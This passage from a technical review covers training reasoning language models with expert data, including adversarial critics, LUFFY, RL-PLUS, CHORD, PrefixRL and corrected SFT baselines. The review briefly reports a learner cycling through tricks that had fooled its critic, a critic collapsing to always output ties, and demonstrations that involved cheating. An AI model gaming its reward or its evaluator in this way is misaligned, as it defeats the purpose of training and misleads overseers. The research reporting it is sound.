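| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the benefit of sharing one model is uncertain, but the last three changes removed most or all of the advantage over SFT. Without the replay buffer, the learner cycled through tricks that had worked against the critic before. After about 300 steps, the rewards swung sharply, and the critic eventually output a tie every time.

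When it couldn't reason, the critic also output a tie every time, because a critic that can't tell good answers from bad gets a reward of 0.55 for a tie and 0.5 for a guess. The learner then gets 0.6 whatever it writes, so all the advantages in GRPO are zero and learning stops.

Sharing one model keeps the overhead moderate. Each training step took 15 percent longer on Countdown and 32 percent longer on DeepMath than it did with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic's judgments only became useful after some training.

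### Can a discriminator replace a verifier?

RARO's critic worked almost as well as a verifier on Countdown, but in experiments by Damani and colleagues, a discriminator without a verifier hardly improved accuracy. The choice of task can't fully explain the difference, because their discriminator also failed on Countdown-Code, which is nearly the same puzzle.

The two critics differ in how much computation they can do before they produce an output. VARL's discriminator is a classifier that reads the response and immediately outputs a probability. Suppose the numbers are 2, 29 and 54 and the target is 56. The expressions $54/2+29$ and $54/2-29$ look almost the same, but only the first is right, so the classifier would have to do the arithmetic internally to tell them apart. RARO's critic can write the calculation out. The strongest evidence that this matters is that RARO falls to roughly the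 level of SFT when its critic doesn't write out its reasoning. This evidence is indirect, though, because that version failed by outputting ties, which VARL's discriminator cannot do.

They also differ in what separates the expert from the learner. RARO's critic sees final answers without the reasoning, so on maths problems it has little style to detect. It is prompted to pick the correct answer, and the Countdown data excludes GPT-5's failures, so picking the expert's answer is nearly the same task as picking the correct one. In program repair, the discriminator sees a whole program and can recognise the size of the edit much more easily than a subtle bug. Damani and colleagues similarly argue that their discriminator would have worked as a verifier if correctness had been easy to learn from the demonstrations. On Countdown-Code, one in ten demonstrations involved cheating, so even a perfect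 discriminator would have learned something other than correctness.

Having the critic compare two answers may also help. RARO lost most of its advantage when the critic judged one answer at a time, and a 3-billion-parameter learner trained with GAD scored 48.9 with a pairwise loss, against 47.9 with an ordinary classification loss. Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences between questions, which a critic scoring one answer at a time has to account for.

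A discriminator on its own might also have improved with longer training. Damani and colleagues used 15,000 puzzles once each in batches of 128, or about 117 updates, while RARO's critic took about 150 steps in maths before its rate of ties settled.

Fanconi and colleagues' results suggest that a critic doesn't always need to write out its reasoning. Their critic is a classifier like VARL's, yet training with it gave higher accuracy than SFT on most of their tests. Its labels depend on whether the final answer agrees with the expert's, so recognising the expert's style helps it less. The information in the labels is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for how well a critic works as its ability to reason.

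There is also some evidence that RARO's critic can distinguish better answers from worse ones, and not only the expert's answers from the learner's. After training, Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem from the 7-billion-parameter learner and used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent, even though the critic no longer had an expert answer for comparison.

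Using RARO's critic on the program-repair data would be a direct way to distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy rose without unit tests, VARL's discriminator would probably be weak because of its design. If the critic rewarded small edits and still missed the bugs, the more likely cause would be the task, since a wrong repair can look exactly like an expert's.

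## Expert samples inside the reinforcement learning update

A discriminator changes the reward, but the learner still has to generate every response itself. On hard problems, every response in a group may fail, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. One remedy is to add an expert's solution to the group and update on it like any other sample.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, selected by how many tokens their expert, DeepSeek-R1, had needed to solve them. On-policy reinforcement learning worked on a set of 7,300 problems that took R1 up to 2,000 tokens, but on a set of 25,400 that took up to 4,000, the training reward collapsed to zero. With their own method, LUFFY, the reward rose on both sets.

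### One expert solution in a group of eight

For each problem, LUFFY goes through four steps:

1. The learner writes seven solutions, and one of R1's solutions joins them.
2. A verifier gives each correct solution a reward of one and each wrong solution zero. R1's solution always earns one, because Yan and colleagues discarded its failures beforehand.
3. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all eight. The experiments leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.
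4. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Each token of the expert's solution has its own weight.

The advantages depend on how many of the learner's own solutions are right.

| Learner's successes out of seven | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
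| 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | – |

The expert's solution therefore has the most effect on the update when the learner fails completely, and none once the learner always succeeds. It never gets a higher advantage than a correct solution by the learner. In the example with two correct methods, B gets the same advantage as the expert's A, so if the learner came to solve the problem every time with B, the update would no longer push it towards A, whereas cloning still would.

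The expert's solution also raises the average reward, which is subtracted from the reward of each of the learner's solutions. The expert's tokens bias the update, but the higher average doesn't bias the learner's part of it, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

### The weight on each expert token

Each expert token should have an importance ratio, but the expert's probabilities are usually unknown, and R1 also splits text into different tokens from the learner's. Yan and colleagues therefore set the denominator, the expert's probability, to 1. The ratio is then simply the learner's probability $p$, and the gradient for a token with advantage $A$ is

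$$A\,\nabla_\theta\, p = A\,p\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

Apart from the advantage, this loss is the same as Wu and colleagues' reweighted cloning loss and has the same weakness. The learner assigned even higher probability to expert tokens it already favoured but learned little from unfamiliar ones. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell much faster than in on-policy training.

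LUFFY's answer is a shaping function, $f(p)=p/(p+\gamma)$ with $\gamma=0.1$, which replaces the ratio. Differentiating it gives

$$A\,\nabla_\theta f(p) = A\,\frac{\gamma\,p}{(p+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

The table compares the weights on $\nabla_\theta \log p$, leaving out the advantage.

| Method | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain ratio with denominator 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
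| LUFFY's shaping function | 0.083 | 0.139 | 0.090 |

A token with probability 0.9 has ninety times the weight of one with probability 0.01 under the plain ratio, but nearly the same weight under shaping. The shaped weight peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.1$ and is roughly $10p$ for much smaller probabilities, so a token with a probability of one in a million has a weight of only 0.00001. The learner would hardly learn to produce that token, yet it would still train on everything the expert wrote afterwards, in a state it would almost never reach by itself.

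How the expert's solutions were weighted mattered more than whether they were included. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems and averaged its scores over six maths benchmarks. On-policy training scored 45.5. Adding the expert's solution with the plain ratio gave 44.4, and shaping raised that to 47.8. Also removing GRPO's clipping from the learner's own samples, where it had been blocking many updates, raised the score to 50.1. Neither shaping nor removing the clipping helped without the expert. Accuracy also depended on the tuned constant $\gamma$, dropping noticeably when it was 0.05 or 0.2.

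### What the invented denominator does

If the learner chooses a token with probability $p$ and the expert chooses it with probability $q$, the correct ratio is $p/q$. Setting the denominator to 1 multiplies this ratio by $q$, which gives too much weight to the expert's most common choices. If the expert divides its choices 60 to 40 between two equally good wordings, the learner drifts towards using only the first, as it does under Wu and colleagues' loss. With the correct ratio, the two wordings would have equal influence on a learner that used each half the time.

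Shaping removes this particular drift. The learner now maximises $0.6f(p)+0.4f(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability for the first wording. Because $f$ flattens as $p$ grows, the maximum lies where

$$\frac{0.6}{(p+0.1)^2}=\frac{0.4}{(1.1-p)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx 0.56.$$

The learner keeps both wordings, in more even proportions than the expert's own. This probably explains much of why shaping kept its entropy up.

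A correct ratio would not have solved the original problem, however, because exact importance sampling recovers the learner's own expected gradient, which is close to zero in the cases where the learner needed help. In the example with two correct methods, the correct weight for the expert's sample of A is 0.01. On-policy sampling gives the same average update toward A, since A turns up once in a hundred attempts and then counts in full. With the expert's sample, the update varies less but is no larger on average. If the learner wrote A once in a million attempts, the correct weight would be one in a million.

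LUFFY departs from the exact correction, which introduces some bias but is necessary for learning expert solutions the learner would not have found itself. It weights each token separately instead of using the product of all the ratios, which would vary too much to be usable anyway. If a solution has twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each, its overall probability is about one in a million, but each token still has a weight of 0.139.

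Yan and colleagues also prove that their update converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy need not be good. The proof assumes that the sampled gradients, before weighting, average to the true gradient, which isn't generally true for expert samples.

### Estimating the expert's probability

Dong and colleagues replace the invented denominator with an estimate. Their method, RL-PLUS, treats each expert token as though it came from an equal mixture of the expert and the previous version of the learner, a technique called multiple importance sampling:

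$$\rho=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta}{\hat\pi_E+\pi_{\text{old}}}, \qquad \hat\pi_E=\tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12\,U.$$

Here $\hat\pi_E$ is the estimate of the expert's probability, and $U$ is a uniform distribution that represents having no knowledge of the expert. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is close to $\pi_\theta$, the ratio can't go much above 2, however poor the estimate is. RL-PLUS also multiplies the advantage by $(1-p)^{0.5}$ to favour tokens whose probability $p$ under the learner is low.

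Their analysis sets $U=1$. If training does the same and the learner still matches its previous version, the weights at probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.039, 0.57 and 0.31. The weights depend heavily on $U$. If $U$ were instead uniform over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would be about 0.000007 for each token, and the ratio would be close to 1.33 for almost any token, which would make the update nearly the same as cloning.

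The mixture has its own bias, because the samples come only from the expert. Even with the expert's true probabilities, outputs that the expert strongly prefers would count almost twice as much as they should, and outputs that only the learner writes would still be missing. Dong and colleagues show that this error is bounded, which improves on a ratio that can grow without limit, but the error can still be large.

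On the same model and six benchmarks as LUFFY, RL-PLUS scored 53.4. Removing the extra factor for unlikely tokens lowered this to 50.9. Setting the denominator to 1 gave 44.6, close to the 44.4 that Yan and colleagues got from the plain ratio, and using the learner's previous probability as the denominator gave 41.7. Another test was supposed to remove only the multiple importance sampling, but its scores match ordinary GRPO's exactly on all six benchmarks, so it seems to have removed the expert data too.

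Dong and colleagues also counted how many problems each model could solve at least once in many attempts. As the number of attempts grew, GRPO's advantage over the untrained model shrank, and on some benchmarks GRPO fell behind. RL-PLUS stayed ahead of both. This is some evidence that expert samples can help a model find solutions it would almost never have produced before, whereas GRPO mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

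### Mixing in a cloning loss

An expert sample doesn't need an advantage at all. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keep the expert out of the GRPO group and add a separate cloning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the special case in which $\mu$ is 1 at first and 0 afterwards. CHORD-µ, one of two versions of the CHORD method, lowers $\mu$ gradually, from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps on maths. When $\mu$ was held constant at 0.02, the cloning loss made little difference, and larger constant values could make the learner perform worse than reinforcement learning alone. Yan and colleagues had a similar result when they added a constant SFT loss, which scored 40.1 against 45.5 for on-policy training.

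CHORD-ϕ keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the learner assigns to that token. The factor is 0.01 at $p=0.01$, 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.09 at $p=0.9$, so training concentrates on tokens the learner is uncertain about. Zhang and colleagues chose this weighting after finding that entropy rose sharply when they left expert tokens unweighted and collapsed when they weighted them by $p$.

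LUFFY, RL-PLUS and CHORD-ϕ all give a token with probability 0.01 less than a tenth of the weight it has in cloning. In the CHORD experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied a factor of the form $(1-p)^\gamma$, which RL-PLUS also uses, directly to the cloning loss, and training broke down. Accuracy on the AMC maths competition was 34.4, compared with 55.0 for reinforcement learning alone. The factor by itself leaves such an unlikely token with almost its full weight, whereas in RL-PLUS the ratio has already cut the weight to about 0.04.

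The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 20,000 maths problems and 5,000 solutions by R1. In a separate experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to use software tools with the help of 500 expert examples.

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
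| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-µ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-ϕ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

CHORD beats SFT followed by reinforcement learning by only one or two points on the AIME tests and in tool use. The difference in solution length is clearer. Maths solutions from R1, the expert, averaged 6,132 tokens, and the original learner's averaged 659. CHORD-µ's solutions ended up almost as long as R1's, at 6,081 tokens, while CHORD-ϕ's settled at 2,444.

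Zhang and colleagues also tested a smaller gap between expert and learner. In the tool-use experiment, they replaced R1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker expert whose answers look more like the learner's. The score for SFT followed by reinforcement learning rose from 76.1 to 77.7 and CHORD-µ's from 77.6 to 78.1, while CHORD-ϕ's hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.3. These differences are small, but they are consistent with how the methods weight expert tokens. A method that copies every expert token at full strength has more to gain from a closer expert than one that already gives less weight to the tokens least likely under the learner's policy.

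### Negative rewards on somebody else's samples

LUFFY and RL-PLUS use only correct expert solutions, so the advantage of an expert solution is never negative. If a dataset also included the expert's failures, their advantages could be negative, which would create a new difficulty.

Suppose a wrong token has probability $p$ under the learner and an advantage of −1. Each time the token appears in the data, an unweighted update lowers its score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. In on-policy training, the learner samples the token with probability $p$, so the average reduction is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and shrinks as the token becomes rare. In a fixed dataset, the token keeps appearing however small $p$ gets, so the reduction approaches its maximum when the learner has all but stopped producing the token. The probability this frees goes mostly to whichever other tokens the learner already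 favoured, right or wrong. Weighting the update by $p$ makes the reduction shrink again, which is one benefit of the importance ratio even when its denominator is made up.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple update with advantage $r-V$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is an adjustable baseline. Lowering $V$ emphasizes good samples, while raising it penalizes bad ones more. They prove that the policy improves if $V$ is no higher than the expected reward, and conclude that off-policy updates should rely more on positive rewards than on negative ones.

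The baseline matters here because a constant no longer cancels out when the samples come from another policy $\mu$. Lowering it by $\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-V+\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last term is the cloning gradient on all the source's samples, good and bad. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore interpret the lower baseline as regularisation that keeps the learner close to the source.

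Their example of what can go wrong has three actions, with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. The source chooses them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. With that average as the baseline, each action's advantage times its frequency is −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. Because the source seldom chooses the third action, which has the highest reward, the learner moves fastest towards the second and ends up choosing it every time, for a reward of 0.8.

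With a baseline of zero, the products are 0, 0.48 and 0.1. The learner then converges to choosing the second action 83 percent of the time and the third 17 percent, and earns 0.83 on average. The improvement is slight, but this learner still tries the best action, so later on-policy training can reinforce it.

Yao and colleagues also offer a justification for group updates that doesn't depend on where the samples came from. Suppose the learner maximises reward minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$. For the best policy $\pi$, the quantity

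$$r(x,y)-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$$

is the same for every response $y$. One can therefore penalise any difference in this quantity between two responses, whoever wrote them. A single gradient step on that penalty, starting from the current policy, is exactly the policy-gradient update with the group average as baseline and no importance ratio. The three-action example shows that this is no guarantee of reaching the best policy, so the data still has to cover the good responses reasonably well.

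In one set of experiments, importance ratios made almost no difference to GRPO, but removing clipping from the basic update made training collapse. Dropping some of the failed samples, or giving successful ones more weight, also worked well. The samples came from older versions of the learner, so the mismatch was far smaller than with an outside expert. It would be risky to conclude from these results that a method like LUFFY can do without both ratios and clipping.

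### The faulty baselines

Yan and colleagues reported scores of 50.1 for LUFFY, 44.1 for SFT on the same R1 solutions, and 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. By these scores, mixing expert samples into the update worked better than cloning them first. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software bugs had weakened the SFT models.

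The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training code often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. When DeepSpeed kept the optimiser in main memory instead of on the graphics processor, it passed on only the first piece's gradients and dropped the rest without an error message. The bug had been there since September 2024.

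The other bug was in the OpenRLHF framework, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and retrained the SFT model three times for each version. Its average score on five maths benchmarks and MMLU-Pro was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the loss fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed and 54.0 with both fixed. Independent training software gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the repaired version is correct. The mixed methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug lowered only the baseline scores they were compared with.

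The next table compares the corrected results with the published ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column averages three tests of science and general knowledge, which the maths training did not cover. SRFT combines SFT and reinforcement learning losses in every batch, with a balance that depends on the learner's entropy.

| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
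| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| SFT, first reported | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT then reinforcement learning, first reported | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| SFT then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| RL-PLUS | 53.4 | 59.1 |

In maths, corrected SFT alone beats LUFFY, and corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats every mixed method in the table by at least 3.6 points. The improvement comes almost entirely from the SFT stage, because reinforcement learning added similar amounts to the faulty SFT model (4.1 points) and the corrected one (4.8 points).

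Dong and colleagues' comparison repeats the first paper's faulty maths scores for SFT and for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Once these are corrected, the 5.2-point lead reported for RL-PLUS becomes a 3.6-point deficit. SRFT's baseline was weak because it used a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers did. When Limozin and colleagues trained SFT with SRFT's settings and then with the usual ones, SRFT's lead over SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

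The correction also weakens Yan and colleagues' explanation for LUFFY's success, which is that SFT copies the expert rigidly while LUFFY selects what is useful. As evidence, they noted that their SFT model's solutions were longer than LUFFY's (4,646 tokens against 2,832) and overlapped more with R1's wording, but that SFT model was trained with the bugs.

Outside maths, the mixed methods do better against the corrected pipeline. SRFT's reported score of 62.5 is higher than the pipeline's 59.9, and so is the 61.8 from the longer LUFFY run, which Limozin and colleagues leave out of their comparison. Corrected SFT alone scores 52.4, still below the 57.3 that Yan and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning alone. This agrees with earlier evidence that cloning can reduce a learner's breadth. The pipeline's first reported score, 44.8, suggested that reinforcement learning couldn't repair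 this damage, but the corrected 59.9 shows that it can.

Limozin and colleagues also reran LUFFY and got 46.3 in maths, well below the published 50.1 and barely above Yan and colleagues' 45.5 for on-policy training. The SFT bugs could not have affected LUFFY's advantage over plain reinforcement learning, but this rerun makes that advantage less certain. It was a single run in different software, so it doesn't refute the original score.

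The gap was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, the kind of learner LUFFY was meant to help. On five maths benchmarks, corrected SFT averaged 33.9 and the full pipeline 43.7. LUFFY scored 14.4 in a rerun, SRFT scored 16.2 in its own paper, and the best of the five mixed methods compared scored 21.5. After SFT, the learner began reinforcement learning with about 60 percent of its attempts correct, whereas LUFFY's training reward never passed 30 percent in 500 steps. One expert solution per group was apparently too little to teach this model the basics while most of its own attempts failed.

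The set-up may explain some of that difference, because three of the five scores come from the original papers, which used a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues did not test RL-PLUS either. The published RL-PLUS scores on the same five benchmarks average 34.4, but RL-PLUS started from an instruction-tuned version of the model.

The computation required depends on how long the reinforcement learning stage lasts. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, SFT followed by reinforcement learning still scored 55.6 in maths and needed about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. Counted the same way, the 500-step version that scored 57.0 would need roughly 14 × 10¹⁹, about twice as many as LUFFY.

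It is unclear how far the correction applies to CHORD. Zhang and colleagues trained their SFT models with LLaMA-Factory, which can trigger the DeepSpeed bug, but only when the optimiser is kept in main memory. They also started from an instruction-tuned model and had far fewer expert solutions, both of which make SFT less attractive.

Limozin and colleagues point out that none of these papers tested a mixed update on top of a properly trained SFT model. Judging by LUFFY's formula, the benefit would probably be modest. The corrected Qwen model started reinforcement learning with more than 80 percent of its attempts correct. At that rate, the expert's average advantage is below 0.18, compared with 0.875 when every attempt fails, so expert solutions would matter mainly on the few problems the learner still couldn't solve.

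## Expert prefixes as starting points

If the learner always fails a problem, another way to use an expert's solution is to give the learner the first part and let it generate the rest. The expert's tokens set the starting state, and the learner trains only on the tokens it generates after them.

The idea is older than language models. In games and simulated robotics, researchers reset the simulator to a state from a demonstration and let the learner act from there. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites many examples, including Salimans and Chen (2018), who trained an agent to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. R3, a language-model version described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), starts the learner near the end of a demonstration and gradually moves the starting point back. Resetting is easy with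 text because the state is only the prompt and the words so far.

### How PrefixRL works

Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. The expert was usually the starting model itself, which they sampled until they had one correct solution to each problem. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length. The learner trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

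Lengthening the prefix can make a problem abruptly easier. On five problems examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped.

PrefixRL masks the gradient on the prefix because the learner would almost never generate those tokens. When Setlur and colleagues trained on the full solutions with importance ratios, the gradients spiked and the reward collapsed. When they ran SFT on the solutions before reinforcement learning, the learner's entropy fell sharply and kept falling during reinforcement learning, so its outputs varied too little for it to explore well.

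With $z$ as a prefix, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_{(x,z)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[r(x,zy)\big] \;+\; \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Training on the added problems could in principle lower the learner's reward on the original ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy maximising the sum of rewards on both sets also maximises reward on the originals, provided that every collected solution is correct and that some policy the learner can represent generates each of them with probability one. That policy would score one, the maximum, on every problem, with or without a prefix, so any other maximiser must do the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy. It also doesn't cover learners too small to solve every problem, which might gain more reward from the three prefixed versions of a problem than from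 the original.

In the example with two correct methods, a learner gets a perfect score if it answers the original question with B and completes A whenever it receives A's opening. So, unlike cloning, PrefixRL isn't biased against B.

### The bound and the distance to the expert

Setlur and colleagues also bound how far the learner remains from the best policy. They analyse a variant that estimates the eventual reward of each action and limits each policy change in KL. After $T$ updates with $N$ completions each, the gap is at most of order

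$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mu$ is the policy that writes the collected solutions, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of reward estimators to choose from.

The KL term describes how sensitive the method is to mismatch. If the learner initially writes A once in a hundred attempts, the KL is $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. If it writes A once in a million attempts, the KL is 13.8, and the learner needs three times as many updates to keep the KL term the same size. A learner relying on its own samples would need 10,000 times as many attempts to see A.

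The size of this KL is less clear for real solutions. Setlur and colleagues put it at about $\log R$ when collecting a solution takes at most $R$ attempts, which is 6.9 for a thousand attempts. That estimate applies when $\mu$ is the starting policy restricted to its successes. But the theorem assumes that $\mu$ always produces one particular solution, and the KL is then that solution's total surprisal. At 0.3 nats per token, a solution of 10,000 tokens would have a KL of 3,000. The proof also appears to lose a factor of the horizon $H$, because it averages over the steps of a solution, whereas the difference in total reward is a sum over those steps. The bound supports using expert solutions that are more probable under the learner's policy, but it predicts training time poorly.

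A worst-case example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a task consists of 50 yes-or-no choices and gives a reward only if all are right. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to guess one sequence out of about $10^{15}$. With prefixes of every length, a model can learn the last choice first, then the one before it, and so on. But the experiments used no prefix shorter than 40 percent of a solution, so performance on the earlier steps must have improved in some other way.

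### Results on hard problems

PrefixRL reached the same training reward as SFT followed by reinforcement learning with about half the computation, including the computation used to collect the solutions. For the Llama learner, its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times as high, a lead of over 45 percentage points. For a Qwen learner with 4 billion parameters, the lead was about 30 points.

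Both methods had access to correct solutions to those problems, so new questions are a better test of generalisation. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL led by 12 points with the same computation. It is efficient partly because it generates less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary reinforcement learning. On prefixed problems, the learner only has to finish the solution.

Prefixes from the Qwen model worked about as well for the Llama learner as the learner's own, and they took less compute to produce because Qwen needed fewer attempts to find correct solutions. Llama's prefixes helped the Qwen learner noticeably less. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's solutions contain fewer intermediate steps that reveal a useful strategy.

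### How the improvement reaches the original problems

To isolate this effect, Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems and tested with prefixes of every length. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually with no prefix. They call this back-generalisation. It was slow when all the training prefixes were very long, but training for up to 800 steps still produced some improvement. When the long prefixes came from Qwen instead of the Llama learner's own model family, the improvement stayed small even after 800 steps.

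One explanation is stitching, in which the learner gets better at finishing from an intermediate state and so succeeds more often when it reaches that state unaided. Suppose it finds the key idea once in 1,000 attempts and can then finish 5 percent of the time. If training raises that 5 percent to 90 percent, its overall success rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,100. Even then, only about one in 140 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. On very hard problems, the learner must therefore also become more likely to reach the useful states.

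In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) train a model on equal numbers of problems with and without a short opening from a human solution, which the model is told to build on. They think backtracking helps what the model learns with the opening carry over to problems without it. A model that reasons at length often returns to earlier steps, so its guided attempts pass through states that it could also reach unaided. When they told the model not to restate or paraphrase the opening, it did better on guided problems but worse on unguided ones, as this explanation predicts.

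Setlur and colleagues argue that the learner's shared weights also transfer strategies from prefixed problems to the original ones. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the learner initially used it in nearly 90 percent of its continuations. During training, it used the theorem less and turned to another that had appeared in under 2 percent of its continuations. It made the same change when answering the original problem, which it had never trained on, so at least in this case it was not simply imitating the prefix.

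In another test, they trained the learner on one problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt. The chance of at least one success in four attempts reached 63 percent on the trained problem and 60 percent on the related one. With ordinary training on the first problem alone, it reached 18 percent. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only three problems and the paper gives conflicting figures for how hard these problems were beforehand.

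### Training on the prefix as well

*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2025) introduces Prefix-RFT, which also trains on some of the expert's tokens. For each problem, the learner writes seven solutions from scratch and continues an eighth from the first part of DeepSeek-R1's solution. The prefixes are long at first, and shorter ones become more common during training.

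The eighth solution receives a single advantage, which applies to the expert's prefix as well as the learner's continuation. If this solution succeeds and the other seven fail, the advantage is 0.875, as in LUFFY. But if the learner succeeds in three of the other seven attempts and fails when continuing from the prefix, the prefix gets an advantage of −0.375 even though it came from a correct solution.

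The importance ratio in Prefix-RFT compares the learner with its own previous version, so it doesn't reduce the weight of unlikely expert tokens as LUFFY's ratio does. Huang and colleagues limit the resulting gradients by training only on the 20% of prefix tokens where the learner's entropy is highest. This leaves out tokens the learner already predicts and those where it assigns high probability to a different token.

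They tested these choices on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging over six maths benchmarks.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |
| Training on every prefix token | 45.7 |
| Training on no prefix tokens | 45.4 |
| All eight attempts start from the prefix, with no training on it | 33.8 |

Differences in the settings may explain why the last two rows seem to contradict PrefixRL. Huang and colleagues used about 46,000 problems of mixed difficulty, many of which the learner could presumably solve without help. In the version that scored 33.8, the learner hardly ever practised starting a solution, and the early prefixes probably covered most of the answer, which is where back-generalisation is slowest. Their learner, unlike PrefixRL's, also hadn't been trained to write long, self-correcting solutions. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

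The Prefix-RFT paper also used the faulty baseline for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, whose corrected score of 57.0 is higher than Prefix-RFT's 51.8.

### Adjusting the length during training

Problems with a fixed-length prefix become too easy as the learner improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts prefix lengths during training to keep the success rate near 50 percent. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, so groups with success rates near 50 percent give GRPO the most variation in reward to compare. The prefixes shrink to nothing by the end of training.

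The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen learner trained on about 6,800 hard problems, with the same amount of training compute for each method. The last column shows results on new problems from the same source.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | New hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.7 | 10.1 | 30.1 |
| SFT then GRPO | 64.7 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| PrefixRL | 65.4 | 13.7 | 36.2 |
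| Prefix-RFT | 67.4 | 13.5 | 36.8 |
| Adjusted prefixes | 70.1 | 17.2 | 48.2 |

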